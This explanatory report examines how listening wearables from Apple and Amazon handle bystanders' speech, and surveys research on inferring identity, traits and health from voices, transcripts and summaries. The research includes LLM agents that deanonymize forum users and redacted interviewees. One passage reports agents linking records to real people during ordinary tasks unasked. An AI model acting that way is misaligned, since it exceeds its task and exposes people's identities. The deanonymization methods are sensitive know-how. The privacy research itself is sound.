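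Software that knew the wearer's voice could at least check whether the wearer had spoken. In *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, Tangermann (2026) cites Victoria Song of The Verge, who says that, to preserve privacy, Apple chose not to train Siri Recap on the wearer's voice. Song says this makes it much harder for Siri to tell when the wearer is having a conversation. Her watch summarised TikTok videos she was watching on her phone as though they were part of her life.

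So Apple avoids keeping a voiceprint of the wearer, but bystanders lose privacy when the watch summarises conversations that have nothing to do with the wearer. A voiceprint would not fully solve this. It would rule out summaries of lectures, which some wearers want, and it would not have excluded the barista's remarks to Cox himself.

Cox was one reporter testing unfinished software for a weekend on its widest setting, so the test cannot show how often Siri Recap picks up other people's conversations. Limiting it to working hours would have kept it from picking up the therapy session. Apple has not given a date for a general release and may improve the software before then. Still, others have had similar problems.

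Siri Recap stays on until the wearer turns it off, so over several weeks of use the CNN reporter accidentally captured private conversations. One was with their husband, and its summary got a key health detail wrong. When a friend told a story about an acquaintance who was helping to produce a musical in Los Angeles, the summary described the reporter as the producer. This mistake is easy to make when the text has no speaker labels, since "I" could refer to anyone. Siri Recap also summarised dialogue from television and video games as if it were real conversation, as Bee had in The Verge's earlier test.

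Some of the summaries were useful. One preserved a detail the reporter wanted for a story, and another included the name of a musician they had recommended to a friend at karaoke. But most were too vague to be much use, and one bullet point read only "Reassurance given that there will be enough food". Vague summaries are less likely to embarrass bystanders, but their limited usefulness gives Apple a commercial reason to make future ones more detailed. Apple has not announced plans to do so.

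The reporter also showed a meeting summary to a colleague who had missed the meeting, and the colleague found that it gave her the gist. This is probably a common use of the feature, which Apple and others promote for meetings. People who never heard a conversation can then read about it, and the participants may not know that a summary exists.

### What bystanders can notice

When a schedule starts or stops Siri Recap, the watch notifies the wearer but not the people nearby. The CNN reporter explains that the watch has no visual indicator "because it's not actually recording". That reasoning holds if an indicator is meant to warn people about a stored recording. But someone about to mention a medical diagnosis probably cares more about whether anyone will have a note of it tomorrow, and an indicator would be just as useful to them on a device that keeps only text.

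Much of the argument over these features has been about the word "recording". Apple's Watch app tells wearers that Siri Recap and Live Rewind "do not create audio recordings". Cox calls this disingenuous, according to Bot Mutiny, because other Apple documents describe the devices taking in audio and then deleting it. Apple seems to mean that no file ever exists that anyone could play back, while Cox means that the device captures the sound. Both can be true of the same 15 seconds. In December, Levytam (2026) reported in *New Hampshire DOJ Examines Apple Watch's Live Rewind and Siri Recap* that New Hampshire's Department of Justice had contacted Apple about the two features.

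Siri Recap is also hard to explain to other people. The CNN reporter usually asks for consent before recording an interview or using Bee, but found it harder to describe a feature that produces neither a recording nor a transcript. By Apple's account, it would be wrong to say "my watch is recording you," but "my watch is taking notes" leaves out that it works from every word. Wearers who find this awkward to explain may not mention the feature at all.

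Fortuna concludes that Apple's safeguards protect the wearer's data from Apple, thieves and courts, but give bystanders no say. This is slightly unfair to Apple, because leaving out speaker labels and keeping the summaries vague do help bystanders, and Live Rewind's chime is for them. Still, Fortuna is right that bystanders cannot refuse, and cannot ask Apple to delete a summary that Apple cannot read.

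### Amazon Bee

Bee's capture is simpler, with one button and a green light. Amazon says the light shows when Bee is "recording", although the company also says it stores no audio. Amazon says Bee processes conversations in real time, but does not explain in its post about the product whether this happens on the band, the phone or a server. A wearer therefore cannot tell from the post where the audio goes before Bee deletes it.

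The transcript and summary stay until the customer deletes them, which Amazon says they can do at any time. Amazon doesn't mention automatic expiry in its post. Bee's Actions feature connects to the wearer's email and calendar, and can use the text to draft an email or create a meeting invitation when the wearer mentions needing one. Amazon has also announced templates that turn a lecture into a study plan or a client meeting into a list of next steps for a salesperson. A client's offhand remark about a budget could end up in a sales file, and perhaps in an email to the salesperson's boss.

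Amazon says Bee "builds a picture of your life that grows richer over time". Bee can only do this if it keeps the text, and Daily Insights depends on months of it. Automatic deletion like Apple's would remove what Bee's customers are paying for.

Since taking over Bee, Amazon has added its main safeguard, a promise that only customers can open their transcripts and summaries. But to find a trend in months of conversations, some program has to read them. That program might run on the customer's phone, or a server might briefly unlock the text and then discard it. Amazon does not say in its post which it uses, and the difference would matter if someone broke into the server. Apple does say which text goes to its servers and what happens to it there.

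The post also claims that Bee needs "no setup, no training", but Siegler had to let his Bee learn his voice, perhaps because he and the post describe different models. Recognizing the wearer's voice should help Bee avoid the mix-up over the musical, but this requires keeping a voiceprint of the wearer.

Because Bee keeps the transcript, the wearer can check a disputed summary against it. The bystander, however, has to know about the summary and persuade the wearer to look. In most other ways a bystander is worse off with Bee than with Siri Recap, because the wearer keeps the bystander's exact words, indefinitely by default.

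Bee, however, has a light. The CNN reporter notes that the lights on such gadgets are not always easy to see, and a stranger would have to know what a small green light on a wristband means. Even so, the reporter felt that Siri Recap was much less intrusive than Bee, for themselves and for the people around them. People may well object more to a device they can see working than to one that gives no sign, even when seeing it work is what lets them object in time.

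Both companies leave it to the wearer to ask bystanders for permission. According to Fortuna, Bee makes the wearer responsible for any data about minors, and Apple advises wearers to be considerate. Cox showed in the café that it is easy not to ask.

### The two products compared

The table gives each company's own account, except for the note on Bee's voice learning, which comes from Siegler's review.

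| | Live Rewind (Apple) | Siri Recap (Apple) | Bee (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A double press, which reaches back 15 seconds | A schedule or a switch, after which it picks out conversations itself | A button press, until a second press or a long silence |
| What it discards | The audio; the text too, about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it | The audio, the transcript and the condensed text; unsaved summaries after up to seven days, if the wearer chooses this setting | The audio |
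| What it keeps | Any snippet the wearer saves, word for word but without speaker labels | Summaries, with any names that people spoke and the filters missed; copies in other apps | Transcripts and summaries, until the customer deletes them; something computed from the wearer's voice, at least on the model Siegler tested |
| What bystanders can notice | A chime, an animation and a microphone symbol, all after the words | Nothing | A green light during capture |

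## What the voice and background sounds reveal before deletion

Siri Recap and Bee extract the words from a conversation and discard the rest of the sound. The discarded sound can reveal who is speaking, roughly how old they are, where they learned the language, whether they are upset or unwell, and what kind of place they are in. Deleting it protects the speaker unless the software has already inferred and saved these details.

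### What sound carries besides words

How fast the vocal folds vibrate sets the pitch of a voice. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, depending on their size and shape, so two people who say the same word at the same pitch still sound different. Men usually have longer vocal folds than women, and children have the shortest, which makes sex and rough age easy to hear. Accent comes from habit, while anger, drink, tiredness and some illnesses change the voice by affecting breathing and muscle control.

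Background sounds, such as a station announcement or the beep of a hospital monitor, can also reveal where somebody is even if nobody mentions it. People can be identified without speaking, too. *FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which individuals were recognised by their breathing.

Some newer language models accept sound directly instead of a transcript. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight versions of such models plain questions about what they could hear, such as whether the speaker was a child or an adult. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The best model differs from row to row.

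| What the listener had to recognise | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| A child in the background | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| Slurred speech | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| A child's voice, as opposed to an adult's | 92.0 | 98.5 |
| Other people talking in the background | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| A native or non-native accent | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| The speaker's age group, out of three | 76.0 | 95.0 |
| The speaker's emotion | 64.3 | 91.2 |
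| An unsuitable background sound | 55.5 | 97.5 |

Most of the speech in these tests was synthetic, and the researchers deliberately made the cues obvious, so the models would probably do worse on recordings from a pendant in a noisy kitchen. Still, they did best on several cues that a bystander might least expect a note-taking device to pick up, such as a child in the room.

### How a voiceprint works

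Software recognises a voice by comparing voiceprints, which are lists of numbers computed from speech. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) uses a well-established neural network that turns a stretch of speech into 192 numbers. Developers train such a network on recordings of thousands of people until clips of the same person give similar lists, whatever the person is saying, and clips of different people give different lists. No single number stands for pitch or accent.

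The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which measures whether they point in the same direction. Suppose a voiceprint had only three numbers, and the wearer's, from set-up, was (3, 4, 0). A new clip gives (8, 6, 0). The software first scales each list to length 1 by dividing it by the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 5 for the first list and 10 for the second. The lists become (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). It then multiplies them position by position and adds up the results:

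0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

A perfect match would score 1. If a bystander's clip gives (0, 3, 4), which scales to (0, 0.6, 0.8), its score against the wearer is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would label the first clip as the wearer and the bystander's clip as somebody else.

A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers but misses the wearer more often. Researchers therefore often summarize a system by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the missed match rate. A perfect system scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

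A 192-number voiceprint takes up 768 bytes at 4 bytes a number, about as much as a fortieth of a second of raw audio. A maker could store voiceprints of a thousand people in the space needed for 24 seconds of that audio.

A voiceprint contains no words, but it can reveal traits of the speaker. Rahman and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the 192 numbers in each voiceprint and tested them on 118 celebrities from YouTube videos. From a single clip, the classifiers identified the speaker's sex correctly 99 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for weighted random guessing. They identified accent, which the researchers approximated by nationality, 64 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for guessing. The gains were smaller for profession (53 percent compared with 42) and age group (76 compared with 71). Averaging over a few hundred clips of each person raised accuracy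 to 75 percent for accent and 60 percent for profession. Some of the success with profession may come from the setting, since actors and politicians probably give interviews in different kinds of rooms.

The researchers then measured how many people such facts would single out. In a group of 72 speakers, 38.9 percent had a unique combination of sex, age group, accent and profession, based on public records. When the software inferred the same four facts from the voice, 31.9 percent were unique, so its mistakes gave only modest protection. In a large city, many people would share the same four facts, but a wearer's regular circle may be about the size of this group.

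General audio models are much worse than voiceprint systems at telling people apart. In one *VoxSafeBench* task, a speaker confided a secret, and then either the same person or an impostor asked for it. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged correctly 77.2 percent of the time in English and told impostors the secret in about 36 percent of cases. Most of the open models scored close to 50 percent, which is chance. A maker that wants to know who is speaking would therefore use voiceprints.

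### What audio models can guess about a stranger

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much 13 general models could guess about speakers they had never heard, covering eight attributes and 22,064 real clips. Many clips came from public lectures, with the correct answers taken from the speakers' biographies and public records. The prompt instructed the models to ignore the meaning of the words and judge only the voice.

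The table shows six of the attributes, with all figures given as percentages of correct answers. The chance rates, except for sex, come from *VoxSafeBench*, which retested five attributes on 2,345 of the clips with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

| Attribute | Chance | Average of nine open models, *HearSay* | Best of 13 models, *HearSay* | Gemini 3 Pro, *VoxSafeBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
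| Sex | 50 | 92.9 | 96.4 | not tested |
| Income | 33.3 | 25.9 | 61.2 | 45.8 |
| Education | 25 | 14.5 | 58.3 | 42.3 |
| Social class | 33.3 | 26.6 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Weight | 25 | 25.0 | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| Health | 50 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 42.9 |

Only the result for sex is strong. On the other five attributes, the average open model did no better than guessing, partly because *HearSay* counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The best scores are higher, but choosing the best of 13 models after the fact favours lucky ones. The second-best score on income, 51.7 percent, came from MERaLION, whose spread of answers was almost the same when it received no sound.

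The models may also have used more than the voice. In one *HearSay* example, a model correctly guessed that a speaker had a doctorate and mentioned the "formal, academic setting". In another, it cited the speaker's vocabulary, despite the instruction to ignore the words. The scores therefore do not measure the voice alone, but this matters little for privacy because a wearable's microphone would also pick up the setting and the vocabulary.

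Newer models have not clearly improved. Gemini 3 Pro beat chance on income, education and weight but not on social class, where the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in the original test. Gemini 3 Pro's figures count only the questions it answered, which slightly inflates them. Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the best scores on income and education, but the closely related Qwen3-Omni scored about 45 percent on both when the second team ran it. Better methods may still infer more from the same audio. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, 2025) found that audio models had limited ability to profile speakers on their own and did better when paired with text models, which note-taking wearables already use.

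Instructing a model not to speculate about people makes it refuse more often to guess some personal attributes. *HearSay* tested such an instruction on six models, and refusals to guess income rose from 28 percent to almost 100 percent, while refusals to guess sex stayed below 1 percent. The instruction doesn't protect speakers from anyone who uses the model without it.

### Why the transcripts did worse than guessing

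*HearSay* also tested models on the transcripts alone. Even the best model was far less accurate than it was with audio, and less accurate than random guessing. This is the best evidence so far that deleting the audio removes information the transcript doesn't preserve. The evidence is convincing for sex and accent, which nearly everyone can hear and few sentences mention.

A below-chance score on transcripts is weaker evidence that they are safe than it may seem. A model should score at chance if the text holds no information, so a lower score needs another explanation. The most likely one is the scoring, which marked a model wrong for replying that it could not tell from the text, while random guessing would have earned some points.

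The clips also contained little speech that would be revealing in a transcript. The health clips were coughs, sighs, laughter and throat-clearing, with no words to transcribe. Many of the accent clips seem to come from people reading the same passage aloud, since words such as "Stella", "slabs" and "snack" turn up in the examples. If so, their transcripts would be nearly identical, and no reader could use them to tell a Russian speaker from a Japanese one. People at dinner, by contrast, talk about their jobs, children and surgeries, and a transcript of that conversation can identify them without the audio.

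### Health and emotion

Health may be what people most want to keep private from a gadget, and general models are bad at detecting it from audio. *HearSay* tested 13 models on 1,452 clips labelled with the speaker's health, and none did better than a coin toss. Neither did any of the eight versions in the *VoxSafeBench* rerun, which scored between 42 and 49 percent. One model correctly judged a speaker to be ill from a deep sigh, reasoning that such sighs go with exhaustion, but this kind of reasoning did not work across the whole set.

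Sound may still hold signs of illness. Researchers have trained specialised systems to detect Parkinson's disease from the voice, and the models in the first table recognised slurred speech, which can come from drink or a stroke, more than 90 percent of the time. But a system trained on patients from one clinic may learn the sound of the clinic's microphone along with the signs of the disease, so a good result there is weak evidence that it would work on a wristband.

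Models recognize emotion in speech with moderate accuracy. The best model in *VoxSafeBench* identified the emotion correctly 64.3 percent of the time, but the test had only 160 clips and excluded recordings in which strong emotions came across weakly. The paper also cites the LISTEN test, in which models tended to answer "neutral" when the words gave no clue and scored close to chance when they had only the tone of voice. Models that appear to detect emotion from tone may be inferring it from the words, which remain in the transcript after the audio is deleted.

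Inaccurate guesses can still do harm, because a wearable that wrongly notes that a friend sounded drunk or angry has created a record about that friend.

### The Halo band kept the results

Amazon has sold a wearable that analysed voices, deleted the speech and kept the analysis. Amazon (2020) announced the Halo Band, a wristband with two microphones, on 27 August 2020. Its Tone feature was meant to show customers how they sounded to other people. A customer who switched it on read sentences aloud to create a voice profile, and the band then took short samples of their speech during the day. Software on the customer's phone rated the energy and positivity of the voice and deleted the samples. Amazon promised that nobody, including the customer, would ever hear them. East Idaho News' *Amazon’s new wearable will judge your tone* noted that Amazon had already been criticised over people listening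 to recordings from its Alexa devices.

According to Amazon's *Halo Privacy Whitepaper* (2020), the company stored the results in its cloud so that customers would still have them after changing phones. The results contained only a summary of the positivity and energy of each phrase, with no audio or transcript. Amazon could therefore keep its promise to delete the audio and still have a record of a customer's moods.

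Amazon's launch announcement suggests that Tone might show a customer being less positive with their family after a difficult work call. Tone was designed to analyse only the customer, so the family's voices would not appear in the results. This made Halo less intrusive for bystanders than Bee, which keeps their words, but a record of how someone sounds at home every evening also reveals something about the people they live with. The labels could be harsh. A Washington Post photograph, reprinted by the Daily Herald, shows the app describing a voice as "disgusted", "irritated" and "angry". Once the samples were deleted, the customer could not play back the moment to check whether the label was fair.

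Amazon said that it did not sell the results or use them for marketing, and that it replaced customers' identities with codes so that nobody could trace the data to a person. The claim about tracing seems too strong, because each customer could open their own results on a new phone. Some part of Amazon's system, holding the secret key, must have been able to match customers with codes, and restricted access kept the codes separate from the identities. The Mozilla Foundation's privacy review, *Amazon Halo*, repeated Amazon's assurances but was "not quite sure yet how Amazon will use this data" beyond showing it to customers.

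Amazon stopped supporting Halo on 31 July 2023 and said it would delete the remaining health data after 1 August. An early customer who never deleted anything could have built up nearly three years of results from voice samples that Amazon said it deleted after processing.

Bee could rate a speaker's mood from the audio before deleting it and still keep its deletion promise. Its Daily Insights feature could find trends in the wearer's feelings from the text alone, but a wearer can't tell from the promise whether it uses only the text.

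### What happens to an enrolled voiceprint

Halo also kept a voiceprint, separate from the speech samples, until the customer deleted it. Amazon wrote that Tone got better at recognising customers the more they used it, which suggests that the voiceprint also drew on everyday speech that the phone then deleted. Bee keeps something similar, at least on the model Siegler tested.

Wearers know that they read sentences aloud, but bystanders would have no such clue that the device could recognise their voices. A maker could save an average of the traces that diarization software computes for each speaker, then use it to recognise that person the next time they spoke near the device. Doing so wouldn't break the maker's promise to delete raw audio, though it might break laws on biometric data.

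A voice is hard to change, unlike a stolen password. A useful promise about voiceprints would therefore cover whether the device computes them for anyone but the wearer, where it stores them and when it deletes them.

### Listening with only part of the sound

Chhaglani and colleagues review several methods meant to prevent these inferences by withholding most of the sound from the software. Kirigami detects speech on the device and removes it, leaving other sounds, but any speech it fails to detect gets through. PrivacyMic removes frequencies between 300 and 8,000 hertz, and SaMoSa takes no more than 1,000 samples a second, too few for most speech to be intelligible.

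These methods aim to hide the words, but Chhaglani and colleagues found that age, sex and ethnicity could still be inferred after masking. Voice pitch probably explains part of this. Most adults speak at a pitch between about 80 and 250 hertz, which is below the band that PrivacyMic removes and low enough for 1,000 samples a second to capture.

FeatureSense gives the software only a few simple measurements of the sound wave, such as its loudness, how often it crosses zero, and whether it is closer to a hiss or a note, and never the wave itself. Its developers scored leakage with an index based on how well age, sex and ethnicity could be inferred. They reported 60.6 percent less leakage than with existing methods, which still leaves about two fifths of it. Since they devised the index themselves, others should check the result with their own.

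FeatureSense still recognised sounds fairly well. It got 81.2 percent right on ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound, 85.3 percent on AudioSet and 97.1 percent on a set of city noises. It needs about 10 milliseconds to process half a second of audio, so it could run all day as a cough counter or siren alert. It can't produce a transcript, which rules it out for Siri Recap and Bee. Cough counts can be sensitive too. Chhaglani and colleagues imagine an insurer combining them with a guess at the customer's age or ethnicity to set premiums.

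Voice anonymisation keeps the words and changes the voice, so it could help with devices that send audio to a server for transcription. Rahman and colleagues ran their classifiers on speech altered by four standard anonymisation systems. The classifiers identified the speaker's sex correctly 80 percent of the time with the weakest system and 47 percent with the strongest, which is no better than guessing. They had learned only from unaltered voices, so an attacker who trained classifiers on altered ones would probably do better. The systems also preserve emotion by design, because researchers want to study it in the altered recordings.

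## What the words alone reveal about a speaker

Disguising or deleting a speaker's voice leaves their words unchanged. Many of the *HearSay* clips contained little worth transcribing, so podcasts, chat logs and interviews provide better evidence of what words reveal about a speaker.

Someone reading a transcript may want to match it, which means deciding whether the same person produced another text. They may also want to identify the speaker by name, usually by searching the web or a list of candidates, or to infer an attribute such as the speaker's age or health, whether or not they know the name. European guidance on anonymous data lists similar risks: linkability, singling out and inference (Liu, Qu and colleagues, *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, 2026).

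Wearers seldom need to match or identify speakers, since they know whom they were talking to. Matching and identification matter once the transcript reaches someone who wasn't there, such as a thief or a firm holding a collection that supposedly contains no names. Attribute inference matters even between friends, because software may infer something a friend chose not to mention.

### Matching speakers by their words

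Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, built a matching test from the transcripts of two collections of English podcasts with over 12,500 speakers. They gave a language model about 200 words from one speaker, roughly 80 seconds of speech, and 20 utterances from either the same speaker or someone else. They told it to judge style, not topic, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the speaker was the same.

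As with voiceprints, a threshold turns these scores into decisions. The researchers' main measure was the equal error rate. At a rate of 0.27, the software wrongly accepts 27 of every 100 pairs from different speakers and wrongly rejects 27 of every 100 pairs from the same speaker.

The two best language models, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3, had equal error rates of 0.253 to 0.285 when the two samples came from different episodes. When every pair came from within one episode, so a shared topic was no longer a clue, their rates rose to between 0.322 and 0.345. SentenceBERT, an older model that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, rose from about 0.35 to 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both language models were already dated at the time of the study, so current ones would probably do better.

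Cutting the text from 200 words to 50 raised the strongest attackers' error rates the most. GPT-5-mini's error rate across episodes rose from 0.285 to 0.350, while SentenceBERT's rose by only 0.038. A Live Rewind snippet is even shorter, at about 38 words.

Podcasters differ from typical bystanders because they talk at length to an audience. The researchers also kept only clean stretches of audio on which two speech recognisers largely agreed. A listening pendant worn in a kitchen would produce patchier text, with other people's words mixed in.

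### What an error rate of 0.27 means in a crowd

Comparing two texts is also much easier than picking one person out of many. Suppose an attacker has an anonymous transcript and 1,000 candidates, one of whom is the speaker, and compares the transcript with a sample from each. At an error rate of 0.27, the true speaker passes with a probability of 0.73, but so do 27 percent of the other 999, or about 270 people. The share of matches that are right is

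0.73 / (0.73 + 999 × 0.27) ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 percent. If the candidates are five colleagues, there are only four others to confuse with the speaker, and the share becomes

0.73 / (0.73 + 4 × 0.27) ≈ 0.40

or about 40 percent, twice what the attacker would get by guessing.

An attacker can also raise the threshold and act only on strong matches. The table shows the effect, based on GPT-5-mini's results on one of the podcast collections and again assuming that the speaker is among the candidates.

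| Threshold | True speakers it recognises | Matches that are right, 1,000 candidates | Matches that are right, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate of 0.27 | 73% | 0.3% | 40% |
| Accepts 1 in 100 strangers | 27.7% | 2.7% | 87% |
| Accepts 1 in 1,000 strangers | 12.1% | 11% | 97% |

In a small group, a cautious attacker's software would usually be right when it reported a match, but most of the time it would report nothing. The equal error rate doesn't capture this. Llama 3.3's rate was almost the same as GPT-5-mini's, yet Llama 3.3 recognised only 13.3 percent of true speakers at the threshold that wrongly accepts 1 stranger in 100.

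These figures probably overstate how well an attacker could tell colleagues apart. People who work together talk about the same things, so the error rates measured within one episode are a better guide. At an error rate of 0.33, only about a third of the matches among five colleagues would be right.

### How much of the matching is context

The researchers also arranged the pairs so that context would either help or mislead the model. When same-speaker pairs came from one episode and different-speaker pairs from different episodes, GPT-5-mini's error rate was 0.090. When they reversed this, it was 0.542, worse than chance, although they had instructed the model to disregard topic.

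In the larger podcast collection, 81.4 percent of the true pairs (two samples from the same speaker) came from the same podcast series, while pairs of different speakers always came from different series. The samples also started at the beginning of an episode, where hosts tend to repeat themselves. With only true pairs from different series, GPT-5-mini's error rate rose from 0.253 to 0.402 and Llama's from 0.262 to 0.391. At an error rate of 0.40, a match among five candidates is right about 27 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Sample length made almost no difference in this stricter test, so the apparent protection from short samples may have come partly from cutting out context.

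*Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) reports that models built for written text did well at telling speakers apart, but their performance dropped considerably when the researchers strictly controlled for topic.

Style is therefore a weak clue, at least for the models in these tests. But someone who steals a wearable's notes can also use context. A transcript that mentions Tuesday's budget meeting and the broken lift in the north building narrows the speaker down to one office, without any analysis of style.

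### Finding a name

Facts about a person identify them in a large crowd far better than style does, because few people share the same combination of job, school and home town. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked their forum accounts, removed the names and links from the forum accounts, and tried to find each owner's account among about 89,000.

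A language model summarised what each user had revealed about themselves. Software turned the summaries into lists of numbers and retrieved the 100 most similar accounts for each LinkedIn profile. One language model then chose the most likely account or none, and a stronger one checked the choice and rated its confidence. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 percent of the matches were right, the system identified 45.1 percent of the people. A method adapted from earlier research identified 0.1 percent.

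The number of candidates mattered much less than it does when matching people by style. With 90 percent of its matches right, the system found 68.3 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent among 89,000. In a separate test on the discussion site Reddit, the researchers calculated that if only one in 10,000 of the people they looked for was in the pool, the system would still find about 9 percent of those who were, with 90 percent of its matches right.

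Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts in public are easier to find than most. The Reddit users had also written many comments, whereas a bystander may have spoken near a wearable only once. But a single conversation can be enough. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, partly redacted to protect them. Lermen's team gave a web-searching AI agent the interviews of 33 who had talked about their past research. It correctly named nine, by the team's own judgement, and probably misidentified two others. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 a profile. Scientists are easier to find by web search than, for example, baristas, because they publish their work under their own names.

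Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked records to real people while doing an ordinary task, even when no one had asked for a name. When asked to identify people from film ratings that Netflix had released without names, agents identified 79.2 percent of them in the case with the fewest clues, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method.

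### Inferring facts about the speaker

Much of the work on attribute inference with language models builds on *Beyond Memorization* by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024). According to Tsaprazlis and colleagues, the study covered eight attributes across 520 real Reddit profiles and showed that ordinary models could infer personal facts from what people write, without having memorised the posts.

Short transcripts reveal less about some traits than the voice does. Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tested whether their models could tell if two podcasters shared a trait. Every system performed near chance on age group. GPT-5-mini's error rate for sex across episodes was 0.377, whereas the simple classifiers in the previous section identified sex correctly 99 percent of the time from one voiceprint. The models did better on accent, with an error rate of 0.268, but they only had to separate North American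 speakers from everyone else, and the correct answers came from software that had analyzed the audio. Deleting the audio therefore removes most of what a short sample would reveal about sex and age.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model removed every message in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then predicted each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

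The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses for a group that were right with the share of its members the model found. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For gender and country, the first 5 percent of a person's history was typically enough. Some of this accuracy is less surprising given that Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese and the filter did not target place names.

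The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It recognised only half of the women as women, placed about half of the Pakistani users elsewhere, often in the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A profile built this way would expose some people and misdescribe others, and the wearer could not easily tell which had happened.

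One conversation about something personal can reveal a lot. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, generated 240 chats between a simulated person in distress and a simulated chatbot. Each person's background came from a US health survey. The language model playing the person was told to treat personal details as private and not volunteer them. Another model read only the chat and tried to infer 21 attributes, from occupation to medication.

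It guessed about nine attributes per chat, and its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time. In the worst case, it got 11 of the 21 attributes right on the first guess and 15 when allowed three guesses for each. These included the person's age, sex, education, profession, diagnoses and counselling history.

Some of the guesses were easy. Anyone could guess that a person seeking help for distress has a mental health condition, and one attribute had only three possible answers, so three guesses were certain to include the right one. The family details are more telling, because the model's first guess about whether somebody was married or had children was right more than 90 percent of the time. The model found about as many attributes to guess at in real counselling transcripts as in the simulated chats, though these were more often age and sex and less often the severity of a depression.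 Cox's watch picked up the same kind of conversation, a therapy session.

### Why removing names is not enough

One remedy is to remove identifying details from the text before storing it. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well this works against an agent that can search the web. They first ran the agent on all 1,250 interviews in the collection that included the scientists' interviews, and kept the 53 (about 4 percent) in which it found verifiable evidence of who was speaking. They then anonymised those 53 in several ways and had three different models try to identify the speakers again.

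AURA, a method for anonymizing interviews, first uses a model with web search to list details that might identify the person interviewed. It then rewrites the interview repeatedly until a model can no longer infer those details, and compares the result with the original to see which passages changed. For only those passages, AURA writes several replacements, checks each version for remaining clues and lost content, and keeps the one that reveals the least about the person.

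| Method | Interviews still identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names, dates and similar identifiers | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier anonymiser that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0 to 76.1% |
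| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The ranges cover the three attacking models. "Information kept" is the share of links a reader could still recover between a fact about the interviewee and something they said.

Removing names left about half to three quarters of these people identifiable. Better protection removed about a quarter of the information, and the method that protected everybody left nothing useful. The researchers warn that a stronger attacker might find clues these three missed.

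The trade-off is worse for a personal memory aid than for a research collection because, as with Apple's filters, the wearer wants to keep the details that would have to be removed. Replacing a friend's name would also hide nothing from a wearer who was there.

### What survives in a summary

Siri Recap keeps a few lines per conversation, far less text than any of these studies used. Few published studies directly test what can be inferred from summaries, and the closest ones use a chatbot's notes or people's online posts rather than a wearable's notes.

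Summarising probably removes a speaker's style. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) disguised the voices in recorded phone calls and then tried to match callers by their words. Accuracy improved as they pooled more utterances from each caller, but fell to around chance when language models rewrote and condensed the transcripts and replaced identifying details with fictional ones. However, the model used to match callers had been trained on Reddit posts, not on rewritten text. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) found that rewriting by a language model did not reliably hide who had written online posts once an attacker pooled up to 16 texts.

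Siri Recap's short, unlabelled summaries remove more than these rewrites do, so they probably keep too little of anyone's style to match to a speaker. The podcast results apply more directly to Bee's transcripts.

Summaries can preserve the general topic of a conversation. In *From Images to Tasks* (2026), a language model labelled what people had wanted from a chatbot in 200 sessions, once from the conversations and once from summaries of them. Its F1 score was 0.85 with the conversations and 0.80 with the summaries. The labels were broad, so these scores are only weak evidence of whether summaries preserve finer details, such as a street or a diagnosis.

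The Hacker News search is more worrying because it compared summaries too. A language model condensed each person's posts into a short profile, which was enough to find nearly half of those people among 89,000 accounts. But the researchers asked for identifying facts, whereas a wearable's summary describes what a conversation was about. Such a summary would identify a bystander only if the conversation was about the bystander's life, which is common enough between friends.

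The closest test is *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), which simulated 300 people, with backgrounds from a US census survey, who each had 80 sessions with an AI assistant. After each session the assistant's model wrote a summary, and every five sessions it read all the summaries so far and guessed 24 attributes, including income, citizenship and disability. The summaries included hints as well as stated facts. They also included guesses by the assistant that the person had not disputed, although the model was told to record only what the person said.

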